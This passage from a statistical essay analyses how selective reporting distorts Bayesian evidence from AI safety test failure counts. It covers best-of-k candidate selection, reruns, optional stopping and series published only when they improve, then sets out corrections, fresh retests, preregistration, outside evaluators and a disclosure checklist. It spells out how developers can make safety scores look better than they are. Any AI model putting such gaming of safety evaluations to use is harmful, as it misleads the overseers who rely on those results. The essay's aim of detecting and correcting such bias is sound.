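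Real candidates are neither identical nor unrelated. Senn models this by giving a class of related drugs a common average, which is itself uncertain. Suppose the best drug has a measured effect of 3, the others average 1, and the noise variance is half the prior variance. With independent priors, the estimate for the best drug is 2, whatever the others' results. If all the drugs in the class have the same true effect, the estimate drops to 1.6 with one other drug in the trial, 1.3 with four and 1.0 with 99. If the drugs vary a lot within their class, the others' results can push the estimate slightly above 2. Senn finds this dependence on the prior disturbing, since a trial of one class gives little information about how much classes differ. In a later guest post, *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (2013), Senn suggests that such a layered prior can partly restore the conventional statistician's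 intuition that selection matters.

For a safety test, the corresponding quantity is how much failure rates vary among one developer's candidates. The developer can estimate this variation from its unpublished scores, but outsiders have to guess.

### Choosing models and choosing scores

The same published number can also mean different things depending on whether the developer discarded models or runs. Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, illustrates the difference with students whose abilities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Each student's exam score is ability plus noise with the same variance, and a college admits everyone who scores above 0. If an admitted student scored 1, a professor at the college should estimate an ability of 0.5, the same as if the college admitted everyone.

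A high-school teacher also has to make predictions, but only from scores above 0. Each student's ability stays the same, and their scores come only from the part of their range above 0. A weak student who contributes a score must have been lucky, so the teacher's estimate for a score of 1 is only 0.10.

A developer that trains many models and releases one that scores well is like the college, because it leaves out most of the weak models. If it instead reruns the test on one model until the score is good, it is like the teacher, because it discards bad scores without changing the model. Publishing the best of 27 runs of one model is mathematically the same as publishing the best of 27 candidates that have the same rate, so the 36% also applies to reruns.

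Rerunning without a limit is even worse. Suppose a developer repeats the 2,800 attempts until a run has two failures or fewer, then publishes that run. The chance that the published count is exactly two is 40% for a model that averages two failures per run and 68% for a model that averages five. A published count of two therefore favors the less safe model. Yekutieli notes that in the extreme case, where the rule allows only the observed value to be published, the data carry no information about the parameter.

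Yekutieli argues that Senn's drug example should usually be corrected for selection, as in the teacher example, because each compound has one fixed effect and repeating the experiment would redraw only the measurements. For two drugs measured at 0 and 2, this lowers the estimate for the better one from 0.4 to 0.16, even though both measurements are reported. The dispute is about which repetitions of the experiment to imagine. For someone who has every score and trusts the prior, Dawid's answer seems right, since no measurement is missing. When a developer has discarded runs, the repetitions actually happened, and the correction is necessary.

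### A prior that doesn't fit the winner

Dawid's argument also depends on the prior being right. Yekutieli simulated 100,000 measurements like those from studies of gene activity, of which 932 were extreme enough to count as discoveries. With the prior that had generated the data, 95% intervals contained the true value for 95.3% of the discoveries. With a flat prior, they contained it for 95.1% of all 100,000 measurements but only 65.4% of the discoveries. Errors even out over the whole collection, but the discoveries tend to be measurements that error has pushed away from the average, and a flat prior doesn't pull them back.

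The Beta(1, 99) prior for the Claude models is not flat, but it was chosen for convenience rather than measured from Anthropic's candidates. Rasines (2020), in *Bayesian Selective Inference*, looks for default priors that keep inferences about a selected parameter well calibrated. The analyst must know how the selection worked to use them.

Even if a prior is correct for candidates in general, using it to measure how much evidence a score has added can be misleading. Suppose each candidate has its own failure rate drawn from a Beta(1, 99) distribution, and a reader knows only that Opus 5 failed five times. Before the reader sees any of the new candidates' scores, the probability of being safer than Opus 5 is 18% for an arbitrary new candidate, 59% for the best scorer of five, and 94% for the best scorer of 27. Once the reader learns that the published candidate failed twice, the probability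 is 86% in all three cases.

So the same two failures raise the probability that a lone candidate is an improvement, but slightly lower it for the best scorer of 27, which would be expected to have fewer failures. The final probability doesn't depend on the selection, but the evidence the score provides does. If a developer picked the best of 27 and says its test result raised the probability of an improvement from 18% to 86%, it is attributing to the score an increase that the search had already produced. Searching among candidates that truly differ is a good way to find a safe model. Under this prior, an average candidate fails 1% of the time, while the best scorer of 27 fails about 0.06% of the time.

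Lastly, the developer may choose versions based on information it doesn't publish, such as a second run of the test or complaints from early users. P(S | y, θ) then depends on θ even when y is known. The direction of the bias depends on the reason for the choice. For example, if a developer held back a model with a good published score because private tests had found it dangerous, the models it did release would be safer than their scores suggest.

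### Series published only when they improve at every step

A developer could also publish a whole series only when the results improve at every step. If k versions have the same failure rate, each order of their counts is equally likely, so the counts fall at every step with a probability of about 1/k!, which is one in six for three versions and one in 120 for five. The order test's largest possible Bayes factor, k!, is the reciprocal of this probability. Ties make a fall at every step less likely when there are few failures. If three versions average five failures each, the counts fall at both steps only 11% of the time, or 24% if ties are allowed.

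A published series of improvements is evidence of real improvement even if the developer would have hidden any other result. In an imaginary collection of 1,200 three-version series, 600 have no change between versions. In the other 600, each version is so much safer than the last that the counts always fall. The developer would publish all 600 genuine series and about 100 of the others, so publication raises the odds that a series shows real improvement from 1:1 to 6:1.

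The rule changes how the evidence divides between the prior odds and the Bayes factor, but not the posterior odds. Write M for the event that the counts fall at every step. For a steady fall against no change,

P(steady fall | M) / P(no change | M) = prior odds × P(M | steady fall) / P(M | no change).

The last ratio can be as high as k!, and the usual Bayes factor for the counts already includes it, because the counts show that M occurred. The odds among published series also include it, so someone who starts from those odds has to divide it out of the Bayes factor. Including it twice would turn odds of 6 to 1 into 36 to 1. A reader could easily make this mistake by reasoning that published series nearly always show real progress and that this one also has a large Bayes factor.

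The published record does mislead anyone who uses it to judge how often models improve, because all 700 published series show steady improvement, while 500 of the original 1,200 did not. It also misleads when the hidden series concern the same models. Suppose a developer runs ten independent safety tests on three versions that are equally safe on all of them, and publishes only one test on which failures fell at every step. Each test has a one-in-six chance of showing that pattern, so the developer will have at least one to publish 84% of the time. The unpublished tests matter if the developer claims that its models are getting safer in general, because general safety would affect the results of all ten. They don't matter if it claims only that the versions improved on the published test, provided that failure rates on different tests are unrelated.

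In the Claude series, such a rule could account for very little. The fall from 70 failures to five is far too large to be luck. If Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 were equally safe, with five expected failures each, the later model would show the lower count 44% of the time. Hiding the series after a tie or a rise would therefore remove only about half of the no-change cases, and the evidence that Fable 5.1 is safer than Opus 5 was already weak.

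### Testing until the score looks good

Developers may also watch the results as they arrive and stop when they like what they see, which statisticians call optional stopping. This makes conventional significance tests reject true null hypotheses too often. According to *Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests*, a tester who checks for significance at the 5% level will reject a true null hypothesis 14% of the time with five looks at the growing data and 32% of the time with 50. If there is no limit on the number of looks, the tester is certain to reject it eventually.

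The Bayes factor is the same whatever the stopping rule. The decision to stop depends only on the attempts already made, so its probability is the same under both hypotheses and cancels. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) concludes that an experimenter who reports a Bayes factor can't fool anyone by stopping early, even in secret. But the report has to include every attempt, and a developer that restarts the count and drops the earlier attempts is hiding data. The argument also doesn't cover training the model further after a bad result and testing it again, because the further-trained model is a new candidate.

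Rouder (2014), in *Optional stopping*, checked the claim by simulation. Half of the simulated experiments had no effect, and the other half had an effect of a known size. Among the experiments with posterior odds of about 3.5 to 1 in favor of no effect, 3,072 came from the half without an effect and 858 from the half with one. This ratio of 3.6 to 1 closely matched the posterior odds. The odds were still accurate when sampling continued until they reached 10 to 1 either way or the experiment had 25 observations. They also remained accurate in another simulation, where Rouder stopped as soon as a conventional test became significant, although this raised that test's false-alarm rate from 5% to 11.5%.

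de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, accept these results and dispute what they show. Rouder drew the true effects from the same prior that the analysis used, so the odds were accurate on average over that prior. de Heide and Grünwald ask whether they are also accurate at each particular value of the unknown quantity, and find that with the default priors most researchers use, they often are not. Only someone whose prior matches their real beliefs well enough to bet on it, they argue, can fully ignore the stopping rule. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) likewise distinguishes three senses in which a Bayes factor can handle optional stopping, and says that whether it does so in practice depends on the models, the priors and the purpose of the analysis.

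Rare failures make this objection serious. Suppose the old version fails 0.1% of the time and the new one 1% of the time, and the developer wants to announce that safety hasn't changed. It uses uniform priors and stops as soon as B₀₁ passes 10, the threshold for "strong" evidence. If neither version fails in n attempts each,

B₀₁ = (n + 1)² / (2n + 1),

which passes 10 after only 19 attempts. The chance that both versions get that far without a failure is 81%. So four times out of five, the developer can stop after 19 attempts per version and report strong evidence of no change, although the new version is ten times worse.

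Rouder's result still holds here. A uniform prior rarely produces two different failure rates that are both 1% or less, so the odds are accurate on average over that prior, but they are badly wrong for the models developers release. With Beta(1, 99) priors, B₀₁ would pass 10 only after about 1,830 attempts per version without a failure, and a model that fails 1% of the time has practically no chance of going that long without one. Stopping early exploits the bad prior, but a developer that had fixed the number of attempts at 19 in advance would have been just as wrong.

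### What an anytime-valid test guarantees

Some tests limit false alarms however often the tester looks. They rely on a property that B₁₀ has when the no-change hypothesis specifies the probability of every result exactly. Averaged over the data that no change would produce, B₁₀ equals one:

Σ p(y | no change) × p(y | rival) / p(y | no change) = Σ p(y | rival) = 1.

The same is true of each new batch of data given the earlier ones, so B₁₀ behaves like the stake in the betting tests of Zhou, Xie and Liu. If nothing has changed, B₁₀ has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so a tester who announces a difference only when it does has at most a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, no matter when the testing stops.

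The usual no-change hypothesis for two versions doesn't meet this condition, because the failure rate they share is unknown. The average of B₁₀ is then one only if it is also taken over the prior for that rate. At some shared rates the average can be above one, and the 5% limit can fail. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* describes "safe tests", which can be seen as a way to choose priors that behave better in this respect.

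Comparing two versions case by case avoids the difficulty. If nothing has changed between versions and only one of them fails a case, it is equally likely to be either one, so the no-change hypothesis has no unknown parameters. The Bayes factor is therefore anytime-valid without adjustment, provided the cases are independent. A developer could update it after every case and stop as soon as it reached 20.

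The guarantee only limits false alarms of a difference. It does not mean that 95% of announced improvements are real, since that depends on how many of the tested versions had improved. It would not have stopped the developer with 19 attempts, because that developer was collecting evidence for no change. It also covers only a single comparison, and the test must include all the data from that comparison. If a developer ran independent anytime-valid tests on 27 unimproved candidates, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, it would have a 75% chance of getting at least one false alarm to publish.

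## Correcting for versions that were not reported

A reader can correct for selective reporting better when the developer discloses more. A reader who has every candidate's score can analyze them together with few extra assumptions. For each piece of information the developer withholds, the reader has to guess what the developer tested and how it chose which results to report.

### When every candidate's score is public

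Suppose Anthropic had tested five candidates for Fable 5.1 and released the one with the fewest failures. The released model failed twice in 2,800 attempts, and suppose the other four failed 4, 5, 6 and 8 times. Five models with the same failure rate would often produce counts this different by chance.

A joint model treats the candidates' failure rates as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from the data:

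yᵢ ~ Binomial(2800, θᵢ)

θᵢ ~ Gamma with mean M and standard deviation vM

M ~ Beta(1, 99)

The gamma distribution is a common choice for positive quantities. The relative spread v measures how much the candidates' true failure rates differ. A spread of 50% means that their standard deviation is half their mean. Opus 5 keeps its own Beta(1, 99) prior. "No change" means only that the released candidate and Opus 5 have the same failure rate, and the other four candidates can still differ.

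| Assumed spread among candidates | Expected failures of the released candidate in a new run of 2,800 | Corrected B₀₁ against Opus 5 | Probability that it is safer than Opus 5, if the rates differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other candidates ignored | 2.9 | 2.8 | 86% |
| 100% | 2.6 | 2.4 | 89% |
| 50% | 3.4 | 3.6 | 81% |
| 25% | 4.4 | 5.0 | 68% |
| None (one shared rate) | 5.2 | 5.6 | 56% |
| Estimated from the data | 3.9 | 4.2 | 75% |

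The last row starts with equal prior probabilities for spreads of 25%, 50% and 100%. The data favor the smallest spread, because the counts vary no more than chance would explain. The joint model therefore pulls the best candidate's estimate from the two observed failures to 3.9, nearly two thirds of the way to the candidates' average of five. The corrected Savage-Dickey ratio in favor of no change rises from 2.8 to 4.2.

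The pull is much weaker if the candidates clearly differ. If they had 2, 10, 25, 40 and 70 failures, the best candidate's estimate would be about three failures and its B₀₁ would be about 2.9. Both are close to the values obtained by ignoring the other candidates.

According to *Bamboozled by Bonferroni*, someone adjusts for multiple tests if their belief about one hypothesis should differ depending on whether they learn the result of one test or of all of them. Here that belief moves from 86% to 75%.

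The joint model assumes that, before seeing the scores, nobody had reason to expect one candidate to be safer than the others. If the released candidate had received extra safety training, it would need its own term in the joint model.

### When only the number of candidates is known

If the developer says only that it tested k candidates and published the best score, the reader has to model the selection. Yekutieli does this by dividing the ordinary likelihood by the probability that a result gets published:

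f_S(y | θ) = f(y | θ) / P(published | θ),

for every result y that the developer would publish. *Inferactive data analysis* (2017) gives a more general form, which replaces a yes-or-no rule with a weight for each result and divides that weight by its average at the given θ.

Take the lowest of k counts when all the candidates share one failure rate θ. The published count is m if every candidate had at least m failures, but not every candidate had more than m. The selection-adjusted likelihood is therefore

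P(lowest count = m | θ) = P(Y ≥ m | θ)ᵏ − P(Y > m | θ)ᵏ,

where Y is the count for a single candidate.

If only one version was tested, the probability of seeing exactly two failures is 27% for a model that averages two failures per run and 8% for one that averages five, so the result favors the safer model by about 3 to 1. If five versions were tested and only the lowest count, two, was reported, those probabilities become 7% and 30%, and the same count favors the less safe model by about 4 to 1. The best-fitting average rises from two failures per run to about four.

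The accuracy of this correction depends on the assumed reporting rule. In one of Yekutieli's examples, a measurement of 3.40 has a noise standard deviation of 1, and the prior is flat. If researchers report only measurements above 3.111 or below −3.111, the adjusted estimate is 1.88, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 4.64. If they report only measurements above 3.111, the estimate is −2.87, with an interval from −15.41 to 3.91. A reader who assumes the wrong rule could easily get a less accurate estimate than one who makes no correction.

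### Lowering the prior odds

Another approach changes the prior odds and leaves the Bayes factor alone. Scott and Berger (2010), in *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem*, point out that the Bayes factor between two fixed models stays the same however many other models an analyst considers. Any penalty for considering many models must therefore come from the prior probabilities. They trace the idea to Jeffreys, who called it "correcting for selection".

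Westfall, Johnson and Utts (1997), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Bonferroni Adjustment*, connect this approach with the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The correction is consistent with a prior in which the probability that every null hypothesis is true stays constant, at 50% for example, however many hypotheses there are. If the k hypotheses are independent, each candidate then has prior odds of improvement of

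2^(1/k) − 1,

which is 1 for one candidate, 0.15 for five and 0.026 for 27.

Suppose a candidate had no failures and Opus 5 had five. The ordinary Bayes factor favors an improvement by 3.9 to 1. Multiplying it by these prior odds gives a probability of improvement of 80% if the candidate was the only one, 37% if it was one of five and 9% if it was one of 27. The statistics program JASP offers a correction of this kind, which *“Leader–Follower” Dynamic Perturbation Manipulates Multi-Item Working Memory in Humans* used to compare its experimental conditions.

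Scott and Berger study how to choose variables for a regression. Giving each variable a 50% chance of having an effect does not correct for the number of variables tested. They instead treat the share of variables that have an effect as unknown and give it a uniform prior. The prior odds favoring no effects over an effect of one particular variable alone are then 30 to 1 with 30 variables and 60 to 1 with 60.

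In a test on simulated data with ten real effects and 90 irrelevant variables, the uncorrected analysis accepted ten of the irrelevant variables and the corrected one accepted none. But the correction also made real effects harder to find. With it, the posterior probability of one moderately strong effect fell from 91% to 34% as the number of irrelevant variables rose from one to 90.

For AI candidates, this method's main weakness is its assumption that each candidate is less likely to be an improvement when the developer tries more of them. That is plausible for near-identical snapshots but not for 27 different training methods. If the prior for each candidate is already well calibrated, no adjustment is needed. Combining lower prior odds with the selection-adjusted likelihood for a shared rate would also penalize the same search twice.

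### When the developer discloses nothing

A reader who doesn't know the number of candidates can ask how many would change the conclusion. The table compares Fable 5.1 with Opus 5, assuming that the two models' failure rates differ. It treats Fable 5.1's two failures as the lowest count among candidates that share one failure rate.

| Candidates tested, including Fable 5.1 | Probability that Fable 5.1 is safer | Bayes factor for safer against less safe |
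|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 5.9 |
| 2 | 78% | 3.6 |
| 3 | 73% | 2.7 |
| 5 | 65% | 1.8 |
| 12 | 49% | 0.98 |

Two hidden candidates are enough to bring the Bayes factor below 3.2, Jeffreys's threshold for "substantial" evidence. With 11 hidden candidates, Fable 5.1 is slightly more likely to be less safe than Opus 5. But the shared rate is a harsh assumption, and the 86% would not change if the rates were independent.

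The comparison with Fable 5 is far more robust. A model with Fable 5's observed failure rate would have two or fewer failures in 2,800 independent attempts less than once in 10²⁷ runs, so no realistic number of unreported versions could explain the result. But unreported versions could explain it if the 2,800 attempts carry only as much information as 134 independent ones, as in the earlier adjustment for repeated test cases. A model with Fable 5's failure rate would complete 134 independent attempts without a failure about 3% of the time, and at least one of about 20 such models would do so half the time.

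#### Why publication-bias models don't help much

Researchers who combine published studies face a similar problem, because journals prefer positive results. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Reproducibility Project* describes Guan and Vandekerckhove's four models of this bias. In one there is no bias, in another non-significant results never appear, and in a third they appear at a constant fraction of the rate for significant ones. Each model predicts a different distribution of published results, which the analyst can compare with the observed one.

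Robust Bayesian meta-analysis averages over many such possibilities. The version in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* has 36 models, one for each combination of whether there is an effect, whether there is variation between studies, and which of eight forms of publication bias, if any, is present. *Meta-analyses in psychology often overestimate evidence for and size of effects* reanalyzed psychology meta-analyses and found that about 53% overestimated the size of the effect and 61% overestimated the evidence for it.

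Three AI versions are too few for this correction. They give only two successive comparisons, and both show fewer failures in the newer version. We would expect this result equally if every new version improved and the developer published everything, or if half the new versions did not improve and the developer hid all of those. The data can't distinguish these cases, so the estimated selection rule would come almost entirely from the prior. The two comparisons are also dependent because both include Opus 5, and robust Bayesian meta-analysis doesn't correct for dependent results.

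A reader could assume the rule instead of estimating it. *Publication bias is bad for science if not necessarily scientists* begins with a scientist who knows exactly which results go unpublished, but calls this assumption "rather strong". The assumption seems even stronger for a private company.

### Retesting on fresh cases

A developer can avoid most of these problems by choosing its version first, then testing that version and its predecessor again. The new results can't have influenced the choice, so given the two versions' failure rates, the probability of the new counts doesn't depend on how many candidates the developer discarded. The ordinary Savage-Dickey calculation therefore applies. The developer has to commit to running the retest only once and to publishing the result whatever it is.

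The retest should use new test cases. A candidate may have won because it happened to handle the original 14 cases well, and it would keep that advantage if the developer reran the same cases.

Leaving out the old scores is also safer. *How best to quantify replication success* compared ways of judging whether a repeated study confirms the original. When publication bias was total, a default Bayes factor did better than meta-analysis, which includes the biased original result. The sceptical p-value, also compared, did as well or slightly better.

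Retesting requires many attempts when failures are rare. If the old version fails 0.2% of the time and the new one 0.1%, a typical result would favor a difference by 10 to 1 only after about 25,000 independent attempts per version, or roughly 50 failures against 25. That is nine times as many attempts as in the Claude test. This calculation uses a normal prior on the log odds ratio with a standard deviation of 1.

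Repeating attempts at the same cases further increases the number of attempts needed. If the correlation between attempts at one case is 0.02, as estimated for Opus 5, the developer could use about 2,950 new cases with ten attempts each, for a total of 29,500 attempts per version. With 200 attempts per case, it would need about 620 cases but 124,500 attempts. Using the same new cases for both versions should reduce these numbers. If the developer writes its test cases by hand, however, the cases may cost more than the attempts.

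### Registering the analysis in advance

Preregistration means recording the hypotheses and methods in a dated public document before seeing the results. OpenAI preregistered the study in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether it could forecast a model's misbehavior before release. The researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and used the rates of unsafe or misleading replies as their forecasts. They then compared the forecasts with the model's behavior after release.

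The researchers registered their predictions for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the model came out. They also committed to 20 categories of misbehavior, three hypotheses, the statistical tests and the dates of the measurement period. After the release, but before looking at the outcomes, they improved their method and registered new predictions on April 20. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two errors in the figures they were comparing with their forecasts.

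The team reported every stage, so readers can see how much these changes mattered. One hypothesis was that the simulation would predict misbehavior rates better than OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts. The p-value was 0.13 with the original predictions, 0.006 with the revised ones and 0.047 after the corrections. Williams and colleagues say that the last figure should not count as confirmatory, although it is below 0.05. The results did not support another hypothesis, that the simulation would predict the rates better than assuming they matched the previous model's.

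The third hypothesis was that no new type of misbehavior would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. Checking this took about 700,000 samples, in which a problem at that rate would appear 20 times on average. The researchers also had to assume that their audit would notice any problem that appeared at least ten times.

For a Savage-Dickey test, the developer would also need to register the prior, the variable that measures the difference between versions, and the list of versions to compare. If it hasn't yet trained all the candidates, it can register the rule for choosing among them and promise to report how many it tested. Registration lets others notice if a developer breaks its own rules, but doesn't prevent it from doing so.

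### Outside evaluators and the law

Some companies won't publish candidate scores because they consider them commercially sensitive. An outside evaluator could check the scores privately and confirm how many candidates there were and how the company chose among them.

This kind of access is becoming more common. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, according to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wants to "close the gap" between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

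The first results show that readers may still have to take a lot on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. That assessment was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and access to a company's most capable models doesn't provide a list of every candidate it tested. But a similar arrangement would work well for correcting selective reporting, because a reader needs only a few numbers to make the corrections above.

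Outsiders can also run the tests. Gray Swan tests each new release on its own benchmarks for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, keeps the test items private and says it publishes every result. Such a test is a fresh retest if the developer never saw the scores while choosing its model. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that developers hand their internal tests to third parties, and that companies report results for current and retired models together.

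Readers can't count on the law for a full list of candidates. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model, and the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for a report before a model goes on the market. Neither applies to a candidate that is rejected before release. It is unclear whether any other current law or code requires developers to disclose every candidate. Some voluntary reports include unreleased models, such as Model 2 in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*.

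### What a report needs to contain

For a reader to compute the test and check it for selective reporting, a developer should publish:

- the number of failures and attempts for each version on each test case, including which cases the versions share
- the dates, settings and grader for each version, with the grader's estimated error rates
- the exact hypotheses, including what "no change" means and which rival it faces
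- the priors, the variable that measures the difference, and the date on which the developer fixed them
- the scores of all candidates tested, or at least their number and how similar they are
- the rule for choosing the released version, and whether safety scores influenced it
- all reruns, discarded attempts and unpublished tests that bear on the claim, and the rule for stopping
- the result of any retest on fresh cases, whatever it showed
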